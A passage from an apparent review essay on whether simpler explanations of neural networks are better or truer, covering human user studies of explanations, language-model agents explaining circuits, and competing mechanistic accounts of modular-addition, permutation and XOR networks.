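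Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra information distracted people from the odd layout. They tested this on 800 more people, using only the two-input model. Without a warning, those who saw the numbers again corrected the mistake by about 0.35 standard deviations less than those who didn't. When a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the two groups no longer clearly differed. The harm was modest and easy to prevent, but it occurred even with only two inputs. An explanation of a language model would contain far more information that could distract readers.

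### How people count causes

The explanations people prefer are not necessarily the ones that help them. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, ran four experiments on whether people judge simpler explanations, meaning those with fewer causes, to be better and more likely to be true. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, a later paper by Pacer and Lombrozo, reported another four experiments, in which people preferred explanations with fewer unexplained causes rather than fewer causes in total. Evidence about probabilities weakened this preference but did not remove it.

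Suppose the lights in a house are off and the freezer has thawed. One explanation is that a storm caused a power cut. Another is that a bulb blew and the freezer broke down. Both explanations have two causes, but in the first the storm explains the power cut, so only the storm is unexplained. If we added that the storm brought down a tree, which cut the power line, the first explanation would have four causes, but the storm would still be the only unexplained one.

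Circuit researchers count every component, including those whose behaviour the rest of the circuit explains. In the string-closing circuit, for example, the attention head adds one to the count, even though the explanation includes the source of its signal. If people judge circuits as they judge everyday causes, they may mind extra intermediate steps less than component counts suggest, and isolated components with no known cause more.

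The preference for simple explanations also depends on the situation. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, 544 adults each compared a simple explanation with a complex one. The preference was strongest when either one cause or two could explain two independent effects. It was modest when either one cause or two jointly sufficient causes could explain a single effect, and it reversed in a third arrangement. So no fixed penalty per cause would reproduce people's judgements. People were also judging which explanation was better or more probable, and someone can prefer an explanation without being able to use it.

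### Accurate explanations that people misread

An explanation that is easy to read can still be wrong about the model. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) warns that readable and persuasive explanations may give people unjustified confidence in a model. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much accuracy matters to readers when explanations look equally simple.

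The study's 200 participants saw wavy lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. An added peak or valley in a short stretch of each line determined its class, and other bumps of similar size made it hard to spot. A heatmap, which uses colour to mark the parts of an input that matter, highlighted a stretch of the line. Depending on the group, 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent of the highlighted stretch fell on the part that determined the class. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent.

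| Correctness of the heatmap | People | Average score | People who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Average scores were 0.76 standard deviations lower with heatmaps that were 70 per cent correct than with fully correct ones, and 0.87 lower with heatmaps that were 55 per cent correct. The difference between 100 and 85 per cent correctness was too uncertain to interpret. Nobody in the two lowest groups scored above 75 per cent, so an explanation that was mostly right was almost useless here. The correctness percentages measure how much two stretches of a line overlap, so they cannot be compared with faithfulness scores for circuits.

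Even among the 51 people shown perfect heatmaps, only 23 scored at least 80 per cent on the predictions. When the researchers asked these 23 what pattern the AI used, 12 described it correctly, nine named the wrong pattern and two reported none. Some of the nine may have understood the rule but struggled to put it into words. Still, the result suggests that simulatability can overstate how well people understand a mechanism, even one as simple as "peak or valley".

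People also judged their own understanding poorly. In the two lowest groups, where scores were close to guessing, 40 and 37 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59 per cent of people shown fully correct heatmaps.

Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *See What I Mean?*, found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy when 455 people interpreted heatmaps of photographs. Average confidence was 73 per cent, but average accuracy was 51 per cent. The researchers distinguish three properties that a single measure of simplicity would combine. Legibility is how clearly people can see the parts of an explanation, readability is how easily they can take in its content, and interpretability is how well it helps them reason about why the model gave its answer. A very short explanation, such as their example "Model output reflects input patterns", could be easy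 to see and read without giving any reason for the model's answer.

All these experiments used rules, price formulas, everyday causes or heatmaps. None used circuits, dictionary features or weight pieces, and Baer and colleagues did not use a trained model. They note that user studies are uncommon throughout research on explaining AI, partly because they are slow and expensive. Such studies are even rarer for mechanistic explanations, and very few published experiments give people a circuit or a set of features and measure how well they can then predict the network. Gao and colleagues used their nested-list circuit to predict a network's mistakes, which is encouraging, but they tested only their own understanding and not that of other readers.

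### Language models in place of readers

Researchers have so many features to label that they mostly use language models both to write the labels and to read them. In a common method, one model looks at text on which a feature is active and writes a label for the feature. Another model sees only the label and some new text, and predicts where the feature will be active. The label's score is how well these predictions match the feature's real activations. The odd-one-out test that Cao and colleagues used for weight pieces is a variation that needs no written label.

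Such a score measures faithfulness, and it rewards longer labels. Suppose a feature is active on every word that starts with S except "short", and a test contains 100 words that start with S, five of them "short". The label "words starting with S" gets 95 right, and "words starting with S, except 'short'" gets all 100. A list of every word that activates the feature would do equally well. Researchers have to limit or penalise length to favour simple labels. The score also covers only when a feature is active, not what the network does as a result.

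*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) gave language models the harder task of explaining the components of a circuit. The study used 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow short, known programs, so the correct role of each of the 163 circuit components was known. For example, in the circuit that computes the share of characters that are "x", an MLP marks each "x" and an attention head averages the marks.

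The models worked as agents that could run their own experiments. For each component, an agent examined the activations, proposed a role and tested the proposal by ablating the component or swapping its activations. If the test failed, it proposed another role. Finally, it chose one of five role names for each component, wrote a short description of what the component did, and said what task the whole circuit performed. The table gives the scores, where 1 is perfect.

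| Model | Role name | Description of the component | Task of the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

All four did better at choosing a role name than at describing what the component did. A name is much shorter, so there is less to get wrong. Also, 72 of the 163 components have the same role, "mapper", so an agent that always gave that answer would score 0.44 on naming. An agent can name a role correctly and still describe the component poorly. Qwen named two thirds of the roles correctly but scored only 0.25 for its descriptions.

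Two language models graded the written answers, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower of the two grades. As a check, two people graded 68 component descriptions from ten of the tasks. Agreement between people and models was 0.76 for the descriptions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the people were judging whether a description matched the known answer, and did not have to use it to predict anything.

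The agents also tried to explain a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. The agent based on Claude explained eight of the circuit's ten components correctly, and the one based on GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. On the small transformers, the stronger models usually began with a sensible hypothesis but failed later because they ran incomplete tests, made coding errors or left hypotheses unresolved. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes of all three kinds.

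### When the simulator already knows the answer

A language model that stands in for a human reader may hardly use the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) studied tests in which a language model, the simulator, tries to predict the outputs of a text classifier, such as one that guesses people's professions from their biographies. The simulator received a description of the task, and sometimes examples and explanations, then predicted the classifier's answers for new texts.

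The classifier was right on half the test texts and wrong on the other half, so a simulator that always gave the true answer would score 50 per cent. On several datasets, simulators that had seen only the task and the class names scored over 70 per cent. They must have matched at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes without having seen any of its answers. Explanations raised the scores of three of the four simulators only slightly and lowered the score of the fourth. This was true whether the explanations were concepts, highlighted words or written reasons.

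The quality of an explanation sometimes made no difference. On texts about dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method linked "dentist" to "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another gave "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against "dentist". The simulator averaged 71.2 per cent with either explanation. Poché and colleagues suspect that simulators mostly solve the classification task themselves, because that is easier than working out how the classifier behaves. Consistent with this, explanations helped most where the classes were easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance.

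One remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class_1", so that the simulator has to learn what each label means. Poché and colleagues then tried a deliberately empty explanation, whose only concept was the name of the predicted class. If the classifier chose Class_0, for example, the explanation might be "surgeon". It beat every real method they tested. This one-word explanation contains no information about how the classifier works, but it gives the simulator the missing meaning of the label. A test that rewarded both brevity and simulatability would therefore rank it first.

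They recommend including this empty explanation in every such test, using several simulators, and choosing more texts that the classifier gets wrong, because knowledge of the subject is less help in predicting its mistakes. People can also rely on what they already know instead of the explanation, so the human studies used aliens and meaningless wavy lines.

### Simple for a person, an expert or an AI?

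The same explanation can take little effort for one reader to understand and a lot for another. "By De Morgan's laws" is a four-word explanation for anyone who has studied logic, but other readers would first need a paragraph of definitions. The invariance theorem doesn't solve this, because its constant would have to cover everything that one reader knows and the other doesn't.

Experts can also use details that hinder other readers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose the three-bathroom apartment because they could see from the model's numbers that the model would add too much for extra bathrooms. Seeing the same numbers made their participants less likely to notice the problem. The researchers were looking for weaknesses and had plenty of time, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the reader's purpose matters as much as the amount of detail. Labarta and colleagues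 include goals, knowledge of the subject and familiarity with the kind of display in their account of understanding.

A language model could read a list of 1,041 edges in seconds, and it would not need a person to sort hundreds of features into labelled groups. An explanation that only an AI understands may be enough to search for faults automatically or to prove a bound on accuracy, because we can check the result without understanding the explanation. But if people need to decide whether to trust a network, someone has to turn the AI's understanding into an explanation they can follow, and that explanation has its own length and errors.

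For circuits and features, it is most reasonable to assume an expert reader, because interpretability researchers are the people who use them. But almost all the human evidence comes from members of the public who spent a few minutes on an unfamiliar task. An expert with a week to spend may have less trouble with new concepts than they did. Anyone who claims that one explanation is simpler than another should therefore state who the reader is, what task the reader has to do with the explanation, and how many bits it takes.

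*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* suggests that epiplexity might describe human readers better than ordinary description length. It would account for a reader's limited time, but researchers would still need a way to represent what the reader already knows.

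## Can simplicity decide between two explanations that both fit the network?

Once we specify the reader, the task and the code, we can say which of two explanations is simpler, but not which is true. Researchers have explained one family of small networks in several conflicting ways, so we can check whether the simplest explanation is the right one.

### Adding on a clock face

Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock, where eight hours after seven o'clock is three o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It eventually got nearly all the other pairs right too. In their explanation, the network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles.

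A twelve-hour clock is enough to show the method. If each hour is 30 degrees, 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, which are −0.87 and −0.5 for 7, and −0.5 and −0.87 for 8. It combines them using two school identities:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0.43 − 0.43 = 0

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1

The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90 degrees, or three o'clock. The network then gives each possible answer c the score cos(a + b − c), which is highest when c is correct. Here 3 scores 1, but 2 and 4 score nearly as high, at 0.87. The network therefore repeats the calculation at other frequencies, where each hour is another multiple of 30 degrees, and adds up the scores.

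| Answer | 30 degrees per hour | 150 degrees per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies. A weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in its output scores, and replacing the scores with this sum lowered the loss. Ablating the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while ablating all the others slightly improved it.

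*Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) calls this method of addition the "clock" algorithm and notes that networks can also learn a different one, called "pizza", or several algorithms at once. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract algorithm instead. Two algorithms that differ in their details can be the same at a more abstract level, so the number of rival explanations depends on how much detail an explanation has to match.

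### Matrices or cosets?

Clock addition is a group operation. A group is a set of elements that we can combine in pairs, where every element has an inverse that undoes it. The 120 ways to rearrange five items, called permutations, also form a group. Combining two permutations means carrying out one after the other. Two teams trained the same kind of network, with one layer of neurons, to do this for all 14,400 pairs, and gave different explanations of how the network works.

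In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) based their account on representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. For the clock, the matrices are rotations. For rearrangements of five items, they can be 5-by-5 matrices of zeros and ones that move the items around. A representation is irreducible if it cannot be split into smaller ones. The 5-by-5 matrices split into a trivial part that never changes and a "standard" representation made of 4-by-4 matrices.

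In their account, the network looks up the matrices for the inputs a and b, multiplies them, and gives each possible answer c the score

trace of ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹)

Here ρ(a) is the matrix for a, c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c, and the trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. With the 5-by-5 matrices, the trace is the number of items left in their original places. If c is right, undoing it puts all five items back and the trace is 5. For any other answer, the trace is at most 3. With the standard representation, every trace is one lower.

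This account covers every finite group, and the trigonometric method is a special case of it. In the main network, the standard representation and the one-number sign representation (which records whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps) together accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variance in the output scores. Removing the rest did not change the loss.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, found no evidence that the network multiplies matrices, except in the trivial case of the sign. They explain the network using subgroups and cosets. A subgroup is a smaller group within the group, such as the 24 permutations that don't move the item in place 1. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed permutation gives a coset. One example is the 24 permutations that move the item in place 5 to place 1.

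In a simplified version of their example, one neuron tests whether the combined permutation belongs to that coset. The first permutation moves the item in place 5 to some other place, or leaves it there. The second fills place 1 with an item from some place. The answer is yes if these two places are the same. The neuron adds two numbers:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First permutation moves the item here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
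| Second permutation takes an item from here | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The sum is zero exactly when the places match, so an active neuron is evidence against the coset. Because the neuron also outputs zero when the sum is negative, the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. Twenty-five tests, one for each pair of places, are enough to identify any permutation.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on five items and 100 on six. In over 99.2 per cent of the neurons, values varied less among inputs from the same coset of some subgroup than among all inputs, and usually hardly varied within a coset. Removing the other neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-item networks.

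The outputs can't show which explanation is right, because counting shared cosets and multiplying matrices give the same scores. If the combined permutation ab and an answer c move three items to the same places, they share three of these cosets. Applying ab and then undoing c leaves those three items in place, so the trace is also 3.

### What happened when researchers tried to prove each account

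In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both accounts had missed. They call it a ρ-set, a set of points that a representation's matrices move onto one another. For four items, the points can be the corners of a tetrahedron, and each permutation rearranges them by rotating or reflecting the tetrahedron. For five items, the simplest set has five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. The permutations that move one chosen point to another form a coset, so matrices and cosets describe different aspects of the same structure.

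The network has at least one neuron for each ordered pair of points b and b′. Together these neurons give an answer z to the inputs x and y the score

−Σ bᵀρ(z)b′ × max(0, bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′)

where the sum is over all pairs and a is a direction shared by all the neurons. Because permutations only move the points around, the sum depends only on how z differs from the right answer. If the formula held exactly, checking one input would therefore check all 14,400.

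Wu and colleagues turned both this account and the coset account into compact proofs of the kind Gross and colleagues developed. Each proof first checks an idealised network and then bounds how far the real one is from it. Wu and colleagues tested both accounts on 100 networks with five items.

| Proof | Average time | Average accuracy certified |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2.20 seconds | 100% |
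| Cosets | Not given | 0% |
| ρ-sets, all 100 networks | 0.75 seconds | 50.4% |
| ρ-sets, the 55 networks that fit the account | Not given separately | 91.7% |

The coset proof certifies nothing because the account leaves too much unspecified. Many choices of numbers would cancel for the right pairs of places, and some would also nearly cancel for wrong pairs. A proof has to hold for even the worst of these choices. Wu and colleagues accept that their proof may have been more pessimistic than necessary, so the bound of zero is only weak evidence against the account.

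The representation account has a different gap. It doesn't explain how neurons multiply when they can only add and cut off negative values. For modular addition, Wu and colleagues describe networks that approximate the multiplication, with a result that includes the extra factor |cos((a − b)/2)|. For two numbers 56 apart, modulo 113, this factor is about 0.01 at frequency 1, so that frequency contributes almost nothing, but it is nearly 1 at frequency 2. Someone who knew the trigonometric account but not this factor would expect one frequency to be enough to find the highest score for every pair.

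In the other 45 networks, either the direction *a* varied between neurons or some pairs of points were missing. All 45 still had the properties that the two earlier teams reported, so checking for those properties would not have revealed the gap that the failed proofs did.

The usual experiments also did a poor job of distinguishing between the accounts. Stander and colleagues had changed their networks in several ways, such as swapping the two inputs' weights or replacing each neuron's cut-off with an absolute value, and the results matched the coset account. Wu and colleagues made the same changes to networks that add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups apart from itself and the one containing only zero, so the coset account can't apply. Every change still had an effect in the same direction as in Stander and colleagues' networks.

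### Which account is simplest?

The table compares the accounts for a network that uses the standard and sign representations. Each neuron has 360 weights, one for each possible value of the first input, the second input and the answer. The second row is an estimate, based on the published definitions, of how many numbers are still needed to specify these weights for a neuron that uses the standard representation.

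| Measure | Representations | Cosets | ρ-sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the general rule | Shortest | Longer | Longest |
| Numbers still needed per neuron | 48 | About 125 | 2, plus a label |
| Parts | 2 representations | 25 tests and the sign | 27 neurons |
| Proof | None from this account alone | Certifies nothing | Faster than trying every input |
| Mathematics needed | Matrices and traces | Subgroups | Both |

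The representation account has the shortest rule and the fewest parts, but its two parts are far more complicated than a yes-or-no test. The coset account probably requires the least mathematics, because a reader can follow it by tracking items from place to place. The ρ-set account has the longest rule and requires the most mathematics, but it is the easiest to check.

The ρ-set account also gives the shortest total description if we include the numbers each account leaves unexplained. At 8 bits per number, describing 25 neurons takes about 9,600 bits beyond its rule under the representation account and 25,000 under the coset account. The ρ-set account takes about 500, including 4.6 bits per neuron to specify which pair of points the neuron uses. Its rule could be 9,000 bits (about 1,100 typed characters) longer than the representation account's rule, and the total would still be lower.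 This estimate leaves out the corrections for small errors, which every account needs, and applies only to networks that fit the ρ-set account.

These comparisons are limited because none of the three papers writes the explanations in a common code or tests them on readers. Wu and colleagues also did not build a proof from representations alone, and their running times don't include labelling the neurons. They repeated the labelling several times for each network and kept the labels that gave the best bound.

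Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the conflict between the first two accounts to argue that the field needs criteria for choosing between explanations. But if researchers had chosen the account with the shorter rule, they would have stopped at representations and would not have found the points or the role of the neurons. Wu and colleagues made progress by demanding more detail.

### Forty-five thousand ways to explain XOR

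Researchers find more competing explanations when they list every possible one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler operations in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". The researchers asked which of these the network uses, and where.

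They ran every possible circuit as a network by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They looked for ways to read each neuron as a logical operation consistent with its activations. The average circuit had 536 such readings, giving 45,543 explanations in all. They also started from two candidate algorithms and swapped activations between inputs to find neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, in 159 different ways.

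As the layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. No network had only one circuit explanation. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations but did not solve the problem. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed.

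A task with two yes-or-no inputs has only four input combinations to test an explanation on, so wrong explanations are hard to rule out and these counts may not generalize to language models. The circuit test is also lenient, because it ignores what the rest of the network does. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. Still, they argue that anyone who thinks the problem goes away at larger scales has to show why.

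Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation, and ask whether anyone should reject a completely different explanation because it has one extra node. Selecting one of 45,543 explanations takes about 15 bits of information. Measuring each explanation's length in bits could provide that much information, but switching to another reasonable description language can change the lengths by more than 15 bits and so make a different explanation the shortest.

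### When the map does the work

To test whether a network carries out an algorithm, researchers need a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tests an algorithm for the indirect-object task that has a single variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. The researchers find the part of the activations that the map assigns to this variable, replace it with the corresponding part from another sentence, and check whether the network now gives the answer the algorithm would give. The share of cases in which it does is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

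Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations of the activations. Sutter and colleagues prove that without some such limit, any algorithm matches any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite.
- Every layer keeps all the information about the input.
- Every layer has activations that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough room to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
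- The network solves the task.

Roughly, a flexible enough map can identify the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would output, and set the activations to values that make the network give that output. The resulting match between the network and the algorithm is not evidence of how the network normally works.

Such maps can also be trained. Using a small reversible neural network as the map, Sutter and colleagues matched the algorithm to untrained language models with random weights with 100 per cent accuracy. They also matched it, less accurately, to two small trained models that cannot do the task. For a model with 410 million weights, an eight-layer map was almost perfectly accurate throughout the model's training, while the accuracy of a linear map rose roughly in line with the model's own ability.

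The complexity of the map therefore has to count as part of the explanation, with a total length of

L(algorithm) + L(map) + L(corrections)

The map counts toward the length of the explanation and can easily take more bits than the algorithm. One of the study's tasks is to decide whether two pairs of inputs are both equal or both unequal, which takes a few dozen bits to state. A rotation of the 16 activations in one layer has up to 120 free numbers, or 960 bits at 8 bits each. For a random network, the map would make up almost all of the explanation.

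Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. Counting bits puts both on the same scale, but the result depends on the code. Allowing only linear maps amounts to using a code in which every nonlinear map has an infinitely long description. This restriction would rule out true explanations if networks store some information nonlinearly.

Testing on new kinds of input helps decide between explanations without requiring a code. When the training and test sentences shared no names, the maps had low accuracy, so they had learned something specific to the training names. They did work on new sentences with familiar names, so testing only on those sentences would not have revealed this.

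### Why should the simpler explanation be the true one?

The clearest argument for simplicity is that simpler models can predict new data better. A curve with more adjustable parameters can fit more of the random noise in its data, and this extra fit does not carry over to new data. The Akaike criterion corrects for this by subtracting one from the total log-likelihood for each parameter. If a curve with three parameters has a total log-likelihood of −100 and one with eight has −97, their scores are −103 and −105, so we should expect the simpler curve to predict better. Sober and other philosophers treat this as a real justification for simplicity, but only under the criterion's assumptions.

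The argument transfers poorly to whole mechanisms. A network's outputs contain no measurement noise, since the same input gives the same result each time. The representation and coset accounts also differ in the steps they describe, not in their number of adjustable parameters, and they predict the same output scores. Some philosophers of science who defend simplicity in mechanistic models accept that the Akaike and Bayesian criteria work for certain parts of a model but help little in comparing complete models. For example, such a criterion might help decide whether to add a sixth frequency to the sum of cosines for modular addition, but not whether the network multiplies matrices.

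A second argument would be that training favours simple mechanisms. Training often includes weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) considers two families of circuit for modular addition, those that generalise and those that memorise. Nanda and colleagues found that their network first memorised its training data, then built the trigonometric mechanism, and finally lost the memorised part through weight decay. In this case, training favoured the mechanism with the shorter description.

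But weight decay doesn't measure length in our notation. In the six-neuron network that computes the absolute value, multiplying a neuron's input weight by a positive number and dividing its output weight by the same number doesn't change the network's output. When the weights are rescaled this way to minimize the penalty, a neuron whose two weights have a product of size p adds 2p. The products on each side of zero add up to 1, so the six neurons have a total penalty of 4. The two-neuron network also has a penalty of 4, and so would one with 600 neurons. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the design with the fewest parts.

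The permutation networks show a similar problem. Two of the representations for five items use 4-by-4 matrices, so they look equally simple, but networks learn one of them much more often. Wu and colleagues explain that the common one needs a ρ-set of five points, and so at least 25 neurons, while the other needs ten points and 100 neurons. The size of the smallest ρ-set predicts how often networks learn each representation, and matrix size does not, but researchers discovered this measure of simplicity only after they understood the mechanism.

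We may instead prefer simple explanations for convenience. They are easier to remember and check, and we can use them first without believing they are more likely to be true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reject this view, since they count simplicity among the properties that indicate truth. Méloux and colleagues allow for it by suggesting that several incompatible explanations may be acceptable if each lets people predict and control the network. They compare such explanations to two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but predict the same results.

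If two explanations predict the same result for every experiment that matters to the user, the user can reasonably choose the more convenient one. When their predictions differ, researchers can run the experiment. For example, the representation account groups neurons by representation, while the coset account groups them by coset. Stander and colleagues found that the output weights of neurons for the same coset had an average correlation of 81.4 per cent. The average was −0.2 per cent for neurons that tested different cosets of the same general type, even though these neurons often shared a representation.
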